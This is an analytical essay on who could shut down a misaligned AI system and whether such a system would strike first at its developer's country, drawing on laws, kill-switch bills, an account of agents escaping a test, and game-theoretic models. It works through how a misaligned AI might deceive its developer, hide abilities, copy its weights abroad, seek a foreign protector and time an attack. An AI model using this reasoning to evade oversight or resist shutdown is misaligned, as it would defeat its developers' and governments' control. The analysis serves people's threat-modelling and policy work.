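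Once the system affects anything outside the company, people other than the developer can also observe it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The victim therefore noticed first, but it could only shut the agents out of its own systems. OpenAI could switch the agents off, but for those four days it did not know they were its own.

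### Power, network and physical access

Some developers own their data centers, while others rent machines from cloud companies. Whoever operates a data center controls its electricity, network connections and physical access. The operator can stop a model running there by cutting the power, without the cooperation of the model or even the developer.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system as relatively straightforward if it runs only in known data centers. If it has spread widely to personal computers, a shutdown may not be feasible. The paper suggests research into last resorts such as turning off parts of the electrical grid or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. An operator may therefore be most able to stop a system early, before it spreads.

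Noticing a misaligned AI is harder for an operator. A cloud company can see how much electricity and network capacity a customer uses, but this may not reveal what the customer's model is doing, and a misaligned system's activity could look like ordinary heavy use. Cloud companies sometimes learn more in other ways. It was reportedly Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, that showed the US government how to bypass Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein describes this as a demonstration against the model's safeguards, though, and it did not depend on control of the data center.

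An operator that does notice has reasons to hesitate. Several customers may share the same equipment, so cutting the power could stop a hospital's records system along with the dangerous model. It could also destroy the logs investigators would need to learn what the model had done. An operator with only a vague suspicion would probably call the developer first, which gives the developer another chance to act but delays any shutdown.

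The operator is still better placed to stop the AI quickly than the electricity company. Data centers have backup power on site, and *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid. Turning the machines off therefore also requires shutting off the generators and batteries, and the people who know how to do that work for the operator.

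### Which governments can order a stop

A government could order a developer to withdraw a model, order an operator to disconnect machines, seize the equipment or have the electricity cut. Whether it may lawfully do any of this is a separate matter. Perez examined forty laws, standards, company policies and other instruments for governing AI, as they stood in early October 2026, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The main public powers are these:

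| Jurisdiction | What authorities can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Temporary suspension or recall of a system | In general, a serious incident must already have happened |
| South Korea | Emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | No agency is in charge, and the recipient may refuse for good cause |
| European Union | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | The order concerns the market, and no authority can itself use the stop function required in high-risk systems |
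| China | Suspension of a generative AI service | The order closes the service but need not halt the model |
| United States | Nothing under any AI law | Export controls reach foreign access, not operation as such |

None of the forty instruments in force covers the servers on which an agent runs, the chips or the power supply. The survey leaves out general emergency and energy laws, which might allow a government to do more. In the United States, however, Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system quickly. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

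The American order of June 2026 was an improvised substitute. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely rested on export regulations, which the government had never enforced to control access to an AI model. Because the order concerned foreign nationals, Anthropic could in principle have obeyed it and kept running both models for its American staff. An order of this kind would do nothing about a misaligned system that a company was using internally.

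The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would fill part of the gap. It would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to stop. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November 2026 and would cover only systems offered to third parties, excluding incidents during structured testing. The breach at Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so even a law prompted by such incidents might have left the developer to decide whether to shut that model down.

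Other proposals are no further along. IT Pro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on September 16 the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate shutdown bill. An independent member of the Australian parliament introduced a bill that month to require shutdown mechanisms and halt the construction of new AI data centers, but Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* notes that parliament had not scheduled further debate. California's governor has proposed letting the state order a shutdown when a developer cannot or will not act. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, such an order would stay in force while the company appealed, and developers would have to plan with their cloud providers how to carry out a shutdown.

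Governments can also get companies to comply without a specific law. In June 2026, OpenAI protested but delayed a model because the US government asked it to. A company would probably put up little resistance if a government told it that its system was about to kill people. The example's 0.8 for the host government's ability is plausible if the developer cooperates. If the developer refuses, the figure is probably much lower under current American law. Using 0.2 instead lowers the government's chance of stopping the system in the first week from 0.11 to about 0.03.

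The government also tends to find out late. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company could discover that a model had deceived its monitors, see no such risk and lawfully say nothing for the first week. California's new plan would shorten the usual deadline to 48 hours. Officials may not understand even a prompt report. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' institute ran two exercises simulating a loss of control and found a real gap in participants' understanding of the consequences.

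The government depends on the developer both to learn of the danger and, in most cases, to act on it. The developer and the government are therefore not separate lines of defense, because a system that deceives the developer also keeps the government from responding for a time.

### When the developer and the machines are in different states

In the example of countries A and B, B's government can stop only the copies on its own territory, while A's government can order the company to withdraw the system everywhere. The June order worked this way, with one letter from Washington cutting off users in every country from two models.

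A state that mostly uses other countries' AI systems can protect itself from some of their effects, but it can seldom stop them. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called in September 2026 for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The British government rejected the idea. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or others built similar ones abroad.

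The developing state, A, can stop the system sooner than a hosting state, B, as long as the developer's own controls work. If the system has locked the engineers out, an order from A to the company does nothing to the copies in B, and only people who can reach the switches can stop them. If nine-tenths of the machines are in B, its operators and government could then stop most of the system soonest.

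How often this would happen depends on where the computing power is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing clusters, which hold an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. By computing performance, about 75 percent of the total in the data was in the United States and about 15 percent in China, and companies owned about 80 percent. The limited coverage makes the national shares rough, but they suggest that an American developer will usually have most of its machines at home, so for now one country is often both the developing and the main hosting state.

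Some large clusters may be outside the country that built the AI they run. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which needs about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Under the plan, the Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate it. The United States could give orders to both operators, while the United Arab Emirates would control the territory, the grid and the police. If a misaligned system were running there and had locked OpenAI out, the Emirati government would be the nearest one able to use force.

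Even a server's location may not determine who can stop an agent. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a software executive gives the example of a European company that moves its AI work to a data center in Frankfurt. The program there may still send requests to a model hosted elsewhere and depend on monitoring services in several other jurisdictions. Germany could halt the program without touching the model, and the state hosting the model could do the reverse. For such a system, "the government of the state they are in" may mean three or four governments, none of which can stop the whole system.

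### A near controller may be a weak one

The least certain figure in the example is the 0.9 for the developer's willingness. If it is 0.2 instead, the developer's chance of stopping the system in the first week drops from 0.49 to just under 0.11, slightly below the host government's.

Past incidents suggest that parties able to stop a harmful AI system often fail to do so. Perez had two AI models independently classify reports of harm from a public database and settled their disagreements by fixed rules and his own review. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm, although a means of stopping it was available in about a third of those (340). Of the 241 systems that were stopped, private organizations such as developers withdrew 76, government agencies halted 58 and courts halted 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34, and built-in technical mechanisms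 stopped the remaining 32.

These numbers don't show who would act soonest against a misaligned system. Most of the incidents involved things like deepfakes and misinformation, only about a tenth involved systems acting with much independence, and some of the stops came long after the harm began. The two models also disagreed in about 40 percent of cases on whether a stop had been feasible. But these incidents give little reason to assume that a company will switch off its own product as soon as it can.

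Commercial pressure is one reason a developer might not stop a misaligned AI quickly. Before the June order, according to a former White House official, the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. That dispute concerned misuse, and Anthropic may have been right about the facts. A company with early and ambiguous signs of misalignment would face the same kind of decision, because it would have to risk its main source of income over a danger it could not yet prove.

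Rivalry between developers adds to the pressure. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic wants the world to be able to pause development of advanced AI but would not pause alone, because less cautious developers could then catch up. Declining to pause research is different from leaving a dangerous system on, and developers did suspend some work after the incidents of 2026. Still, a company that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to treat a warning sign as a fault it can fix while the system runs. Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit them to delaying or withholding development or release in some circumstances, but none provides for halting a model already running.

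A government competing with other countries to lead in AI may hesitate too, because shutting down a leading model would interrupt every business that relies on it and might give another country the lead. Rozenshtein thought the US government wanted to settle its dispute with Anthropic quickly, in part because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

Late detection makes even a developer that is entirely willing to act less likely to stop a misaligned system. If the system hides its aims well enough to reduce the developer's chance of noticing in the first week from 0.6 to 0.1, the developer's chance of stopping it falls to 0.08. The host government's chance would probably fall too, since it relies on the developer for warning. The developer might still be the nearest controller, but the system would have little to gain from attacking the developer, and an attack could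 alert the developer.

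## Whether the nearest threat is dealt with first

The third premise is that a misaligned system deals with the nearest threat first. The developer may be the most likely to stop the system in its first week, but someone else may be a greater threat to its goal in the long run.

The nearest threat to a misaligned AI is the party most likely to stop it soon, while the greatest threat is the party most likely to keep it from ever reaching its goal. For example, an engineer in country A who can withdraw the model this afternoon is a near threat, but a laboratory in another country may be a greater one if it is a year away from finishing a more powerful AI with incompatible goals.

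### Why an early threat would usually come first

A system whose goal takes ten years cannot carry out its later plans if someone stops it in the first week. It therefore seems to have a reason to deal with early threats first, whatever their size.

Suppose the developer has a 0.49 chance of stopping the system in the first week, as in the invented example above, and a rival AI would have a 0.8 chance of stopping it in the second year. The system can deal with one threat a week and always succeeds. If it starts with the developer and then turns to the rival, it survives both. If it starts with the rival, the developer has a 0.49 chance of stopping it that week. The rival is the greater threat, but the system should still start with the developer because it can deal with the rival any time before the second year.

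The system should instead start with the rival if the rival project will be too well protected to attack after this week. If it deals with the developer first, it gets through the week but has only a 0.2 chance of surviving the rival later. If it deals with the rival first, it has a 0.51 chance of surviving the week and can deal with the developer afterward. The order depends on which opportunity closes first, and the size of a threat matters only when the system can't deal with both in time.

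These examples assume that acting against the developer always works. If the system hides its aims well, the developer's chance of stopping it in the first week may be only 0.08. If an attack has a 0.10 chance of failing and causing immediate shutdown, waiting is slightly safer that week. If the developer's weekly chance stays the same, the risk of waiting grows to about 0.15 over two weeks, and attacking becomes the better choice. Whether the system should move against the nearest threat at once therefore depends on how long it expects to stay hidden.

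Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a misaligned AI only before it became superintelligent, that is, far more capable than humans. People might therefore want to shut it down before then, and the AI might want to disable them first. Both could have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. But the same reasoning applies to anyone who might stop the AI, including people outside the builder's country.

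### Competing AI projects

One candidate for the greatest threat is another AI. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence would act early to prevent competitors. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a serious problem for the first even if the people themselves had no chance against it. Soares thinks the first would find it easier to get rid of humanity than to protect everything it builds from the next AI people make, or to watch everyone closely enough to catch them trying to make one.

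Soares describes an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and he treats humanity as a single party. In practice, only a few groups could build a second superintelligence. By his reasoning, the most urgent target is whichever group is closest to finishing one. If that group is in another country, the AI has a reason to act abroad before acting at home.

However, the system's closest competitor may also be in the country that built it. Because so much AI computing power is in the United States, an American system's strongest competitor could well belong to another American company. It could even belong to the same company, since developers usually work on their next model while people are using the current one. In these cases, the system would still act first against the country that built it, but to prevent competition rather than to avoid shutdown.

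The more powerful an AI already is, the less urgently it needs to stop competitors. In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that strong would have little need to hurry. A weaker one could not safely ignore human projects, but it would also still depend on its developer's machines.

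Christiano was more worried about conflict between powerful AI systems, in which a system that grew a few days faster than another could end up with a much larger share of the world's resources. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. A misaligned system may be preoccupied with existing AI systems if Christiano is right, while if Soares is right, the crucial time is before a competing system is finished. Neither view implies that the system would deal with its own developer first just because the developer is nearby.

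A foreign project might also be easier to attack than the developer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which would help conceal an attack on a model's training data or weights. They are discussing attacks by states, but a misaligned system could use the same methods. The rival's engineers might think training had gone badly, and the system's developer would have no failure of its own to investigate. If A's government had asked the system to help sabotage foreign projects, the system could even remove a competitor with its controllers' approval.

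Close competition could also make the developer a weaker obstacle. Lukas Gloor argues in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) that keeping an AI off the internet limits what it can do, which gives other, possibly less careful teams time to catch up. The closer those teams are, the more tempting it is to give the AI riskier access. A close competitor is therefore a more urgent target for a misaligned AI, and may also lead the developer to give the AI the access it needs to reach that target.

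### States that might attack the project

A foreign government could also try to stop the system. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that the leading powers are already in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project before it is finished. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because they expect a devastating response.

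A rival state would have a motive to do this whether or not the AI was misaligned. If the builder lost control, the AI itself could threaten the rival's survival. If the builder kept control, it could use the AI against the rival.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures. Rivals would start by spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings. They could then secretly steal the model's weights or interfere with its training. The next step would be open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks on the same places. At the top, rivals would attack many data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

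They think a developer could not reliably protect itself against all this. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it.

The threat of attack by a rival state limits what a misaligned system can gain by deceiving its developer. If the system convinces the engineers that it is safe and obedient, they have no reason to switch it off. A rival state might still attack, because it also fears an obedient AI in its enemy's hands. To avoid that attack, the system would have to look weak.

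In the earlier example, a foreign state had only a 0.01 chance of stopping the system in the first week. A rival with spies inside the company and an attack already prepared would be a much nearer threat. If it has a 0.5 chance of noticing, a 0.6 chance of being able to act and a 0.6 chance of being willing, its chance of stopping the system is 0.18. That is higher than the host government's 0.11 but well below the developer's 0.49.

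The threat of foreign sabotage may also give the system a reason to leave its developer alone. The developer guards the data centers, looks for intruders and repairs damage. Until the system can do these things itself, it would be more exposed to everyone else if it successfully attacked the developer. It might do better to help the developer improve security, even though the developer is also best placed to shut it down.

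### Whether the threat of sabotage is credible

Critics doubt that states could carry out this policy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But spies who read the engineers' messages mostly learn what the engineers know. If the system hides some of its abilities from its developer, it will probably hide them from foreign intelligence too.

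Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would act even with good information. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to end a rival's program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking war over research that looks harmless. However, Rendall and colleagues note that states have taken such risks before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and think states would be especially likely to do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

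According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The article defends MAIM by arguing that a state seeking complete dominance is the aggressor, so threatening to sabotage its project is self-defense. Whether the threat is legitimate matters less to a misaligned system, which would only need to know whether the attack was likely.

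Other RAND researchers propose policies that would make an attack less likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter hostile military uses of AI, whatever course the technology takes. If governments took this advice, foreign states would threaten a system in A less, and the developer would more clearly remain the nearest threat.

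If a foreign state attacked a data center, the damage would fall mainly on the country hosting it. A missile aimed at the planned American-operated cluster in Abu Dhabi would land in the United Arab Emirates, even if the AI running there came from California. An attack on a power plant could also cut off electricity to nearby homes and hospitals. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers in remote areas so that attacks on them would not endanger cities.

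For American developers, the hosting state would usually be the builder's own country. This supports the idea that the builder is hit first, and it does not rely on the third premise. A rival government could attack simply because it feared the system, so the builder's people could suffer even if the system had been perfectly obedient and had not acted against anyone.

### Copies in other countries

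A misaligned system might move out of its controllers' reach instead of acting against them. Gloor suggests that a superintelligence could use malware to put partial copies of itself on computers around the world, so it would still have options if someone destroyed the original or cut its internet connection. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that spreads copies across scattered data centers and steals money to fund further projects. They compare this to North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

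METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a similar danger in its rogue replication threat model of November 2024. In that model, AI agents outside anyone's control obtain money and computing power and use them to run more copies of themselves. Evaluators have since tested separate parts of this process, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights to another machine. A system that can do each part in a test might still fail to do them all in order while people try to stop it.

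A copied model also does nothing until a computer runs it. The most capable models need many specialized chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centers. The office computers of the hospital network in C could store pieces of the system, but they probably couldn't run it at close to full strength. To keep its abilities, the system has to run on machines that belong to other operators in places with their own governments, so escaping its first controllers puts it under the control of several others.

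Having several copies would help the system because people would have to stop all of them. Suppose each copy has a 0.49 chance of being stopped in the first week, independently of the others. The chance that people stop both of two copies is then 0.24, and for all of five copies it is about 0.03. In reality, the chances would not be independent, because a developer that found one copy would warn everyone else. The chance of stopping all five would therefore be higher than 0.03, though probably still lower than the chance of stopping one.

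Copies abroad also change which party is nearest. Suppose a system that originally ran only in A moves most of its copies to a foreign state. The developer's ability to stop most of the system falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If the developer's chance of noticing and its willingness to act stay the same, its overall chance of success in the first week falls from 0.49 to 0.16. That is still above the 0.11 for A's government, so the move alone does not change their order.

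But the move also affects the governments. A's government can no longer send its own police to most of the machines, so suppose its ability falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Suppose also that the foreign state's ability rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and that its willingness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 because it can now act on its own territory without attacking another country. The last column of the table is for the case where a warning from the developer also raises the foreign state's chance of noticing from 0.1 to 0.3.

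| Party | All copies in A | Most copies abroad | Most copies abroad, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A's government | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Foreign state | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

As soon as the foreign state hosts the copies, it becomes more likely than A's government to stop the system. After a warning, it also becomes slightly more likely than the developer to do so. If the system dealt with the nearest threat at that point, it would act against a country that had no part in building it and may not have known the copies were there.

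To get that far, however, the system would first have to take its weights from the company in A without permission or trick someone into moving them, so its first act would still be against that company, as the argument predicts. The company might lose only control of the copies. Once they were running elsewhere, the system would have less reason to attack the company, though it would still have some, because the company knows more about the system than anyone else and could help other countries find it.

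### Offering itself to a foreign government

A copy that has to hide can use only as much computing power as it can take without attracting attention. Gloor suggested in 2016 that a superintelligence might look for a protector instead. It could send its source code and detailed engineering instructions to foreign governments, preferably ones with little to lose and a lot to gain. It would promise to help them dominate the world if they built a second version and gave it access to all their strategic resources.

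He included this among several ways an AI could survive if someone destroyed the original. He also expected that a new AI would have to plan for interference from its own government, foreign governments and activist groups, even if its creators had no plans to shut it down. The offer would turn one of these possible enemies into an ally. A government that accepted it would not want to switch the system off and might use its army to stop others from doing so.

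The plan has several weaknesses. A modern system would need to send its weights as well as its source code, and the foreign government would need enough chips to run them. The governments with the least to lose are often poor or under sanctions, and most AI computing power seems to be in the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to track advanced chips and prevent smuggling to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states. If that worked, it would also leave a misaligned AI with fewer possible protectors.

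The system would also have to reveal itself. A government that received the offer might take it for a trick by a foreign intelligence service. It could tell A what had happened, or keep the weights and try to retrain the system to serve its own purposes. A system that wants to protect its present goal would be no better off being retrained by a foreign government than by its developer.

If a government did take the system in, its officials would control the machines and could switch them off sooner than anyone in A. Once the system no longer needed their protection, they would be the nearest threat to it. A would then face a dangerous AI project in another country, and would have the same motive for sabotage that MAIM attributes to rivals. The host country would be the target of both the system's next move and any attack from outside.

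### When the developer would come first

The third premise is most plausible when three conditions hold together:

- **One site.** All the system's copies are in one place, or at least within reach of one party that can stop them all. Overcoming that party then removes most of the danger of shutdown.
- **Early detection.** The developer is likely to discover the problem soon, so the system can't safely wait for a better opportunity.
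- **No close competitor.** Nobody else is about to finish an AI that could defeat the system, so other threats can wait.

A company that is far ahead of its rivals and keeps its best system for internal use might meet all three conditions. Its machines can be in different buildings as long as its engineers can shut them all down. The condition about competitors is the hardest to meet at present, because several companies in the United States and China are trying to build more powerful systems.

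That condition can be weaker for an argument about countries. If the only close competitor is another company in A, the system will act first against someone in A, whether it starts with its developer or the competitor. If there is a close competitor abroad, the system could act first against another country instead.

If the developer is likely to detect the misalignment within days, the system has an urgent reason to act against the developer, but it may have to do so before it has money, allies or copies elsewhere. The premise that the nearest threat is dealt with first may therefore be most likely to hold when the system is still weak enough that its first move could fail.

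## Whether dealing with an obstacle means harming it

The fourth premise is that dealing with a threat means harming it. A misaligned system could deceive the people able to stop it, win them over, move out of their reach, bargain with them or attack them. The harm to the developing state depends on which of these the system does.

| Method | Harm to the developing state | When | Would it notice? |
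|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive | None directly, but it loses the chance to correct the system | Later, if the system uses the time to do damage | Not while the deception works |
| Win over | Decisions that serve the system at the public's expense | Gradually | It would see the decisions but perhaps not the system's influence |
| Leave their reach | Stolen weights and loss of control over the copies | At the escape, with any later damage possibly elsewhere | Perhaps only once the copies are running |
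| Bargain | Whatever it agrees to give up | As it keeps its side of the deal | Yes |
| Attack | Deaths, destruction or loss of its power to govern | At once | Yes, though it might not know who was responsible |

Only an attack has to hurt anyone directly.

### Deceit, persuasion and escape

Deceiving people takes a system little effort, but it has to keep the deception up. If each week of testing gives the developer a 2 percent chance of noticing that something is wrong, the system has about a one-in-three chance of staying hidden for a year. Deceit mostly gives the system time, and the harm depends on how the system uses it. If false test results persuade the company in A to sell the system to the hospital network in C, the first victims may be patients in C.

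A system does not need to fool a controller who already wants it to keep running. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that a misaligned AI might manipulate its owners into taking on projects that serve its own ends. It could also appeal to the public. The OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026) summarizes the historian's warning that AI systems could soon use what they know about users personally to sway debates about the systems' own rights. Voters in A might support a law that makes the system harder to shut down, unaware that the system had shaped the arguments for it. The law would harm them only if it delayed the response to something dangerous the system later did.

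A system that escapes abroad takes something valuable from its developer but may otherwise leave A alone. It might not need to go abroad. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that tries to transfer itself to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or a little freedom. If the competitor is also in A, the developer loses its most valuable product, but the country as a whole may lose very little.

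### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

To bargain, an AI has to reveal that it has a goal its controllers do not share, which gives them a reason to shut it down. But fighting would harm both sides, so if they could foresee the result, they would do better to agree on how to divide what they would fight over. Anyone who predicts violence therefore has to explain why the two sides would not reach a deal.

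In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein bases his explanation on the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to study conflicts between states. He applies it to AI systems with roughly human capabilities, because a much stronger system might have nothing to fear from a fight.

Suppose the system has a 0.3 chance of winning a war, the war would destroy 20 percent of the disputed resources, and the winner would take the rest. The system can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the original resources from fighting, and humans can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Any agreement that gives the system between 24 and 44 percent is better for both sides than war.

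Private information can make such an agreement impossible. If the system believes its chance of winning is 0.6, it expects to gain 48 percent of the resources by fighting. Humans who still put its chance at 0.3 expect to gain 56 percent. The two sides together would therefore want at least 104 percent of the resources to keep the peace.

Goldstein considers this kind of disagreement especially likely between humans and AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Some people may also assume that an AI will always be an obedient tool, and so see nothing to negotiate.

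Both sides also have an incentive to exaggerate their strength, so neither can rely on the other's claims. The system could prove its strength by revealing, for example, a flaw in the data center's security that would let it lock out the engineers. But the engineers would then fix the flaw, and the system would lose its advantage.

Even if both sides agree on the odds today, the odds may change. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power as developers use more data and computing power, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AI helps to improve AI. If humans have a 0.7 chance of winning now but expect only 0.3 next year, they have little reason to accept a bargain that the system can reopen later, and may prefer to attack while they are stronger. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A system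 that foresees such an attack has a reason to strike first, even though it would be stronger if it could safely wait.

The underlying difficulty is that neither side can make a promise the other has reason to believe. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this difficulty is common to wars fought to stop a rival's rise and attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first. Goldstein's clearest example for AI is the off switch. The company might promise to keep a system running if the system accepts a reliable switch. Once the switch works, the system cannot hold the company to its promise, because it has given up the power that made the company willing to bargain.

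Better technology might solve part of this problem. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which considers deals among AI systems, lists tools for examining an AI system's inner workings as a way to verify its commitments. Such tools could also help people check whether a system intends to keep a commitment to them, but the system would still need a reason to trust the people.

Goldstein's model has only two sides, AI and humanity, so it cannot show which country would suffer first. But he does note that data centers may be inside cities, so a human attack on an AI, like an attack by a rival state, could kill many civilians in the hosting state. He is also especially worried about an AI revolt in a state with weak political institutions, since such states are more prone to civil war. That state might have had no part in building the AI.

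### A game in which both sides attack

The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein connect the danger more closely to the developer. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may shut it down or retrain it at will. If the system resisted, the government would almost certainly help the owner. A misaligned AI would therefore want to disempower its owner and the governments that back the owner, though it might also want to disempower the rest of humanity.

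They describe the conflict as a game with the following payoffs. The exact numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

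The game supports the fourth premise less than it seems to. For Salib and Goldstein, anything that might keep humans from pursuing their goals counts as an attack, and that could include a bloodless takeover. They also acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, including some in which attacking is not always the best choice.

Salib and Goldstein's argument also suggests that an attack would spread beyond the country that built the AI. An AI that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down would face reprisals from many more people, so they conclude that it would try to disable its opponents permanently. If foreign governments would come to the builder's aid, the AI has a reason to attack them as well. The builder's country might then be among the first harmed without being harmed more than the others.

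### Whether legal rights could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein argue that harsher punishments would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. They also doubt that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right benefits the AI but disadvantages its owner, so the AI would have reason to expect people to withdraw it later.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Both sides would gain from the trade, and a court could enforce a contract that small. A court could not enforce a promise never to overthrow humanity, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful revolt.

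In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack ends the trading. If the two sides stay at peace, they can keep trading, and after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

This depends on how long the system expects the trading to last. If trading has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending after each exchange, the system can expect only about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, so a surprise attack would still be better. Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to later gains would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but in this example no number would be enough. Peace would be worth more than 5,000 only if the chance of trading ending were below 0.06 percent per exchange.

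Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities with a history of trade between the two groups. In an experiment in Israel, people who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these conflicts could not copy themselves, and neither side was likely to become far more capable than the other within a few years.

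### Attacking now or waiting

If a misaligned system expects no acceptable deal, it may still have reason to wait before attacking. Suppose an attack now would have a 0.3 chance of success. If the system waits a year, it has a 0.8 chance of escaping discovery, and an attack would then have a 0.6 chance of success. Waiting gives it an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it waits.

In this example, discovery or a failed attack leads to shutdown, and the system cares only about its chance of success. If its chance of escaping discovery were 0.5, waiting would give it a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of success, the same as attacking now. If its chance of escaping discovery were lower, it would do better to attack at once. Salib and Goldstein likewise accept that an AI might delay an attack to plan it better, if it could still strike first.

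Closer oversight can therefore prevent an attack or hasten one. The next table compares three cases. In the second, the company gets better at detecting misalignment, and the system's chance of escaping discovery falls to 0.4. In the third, the company also limits the system's access to machines and networks, so an immediate attack has a 0.1 chance of success.

| | Success if it attacks now | Success if it waits | Choice | Chance that it attacks at all |
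|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.30 | 0.48 | Wait | 0.80 |
| Better detection | 0.30 | 0.24 | Attack now | 1.00 |
| Better detection and less access | 0.10 | 0.24 | Wait | 0.40 |

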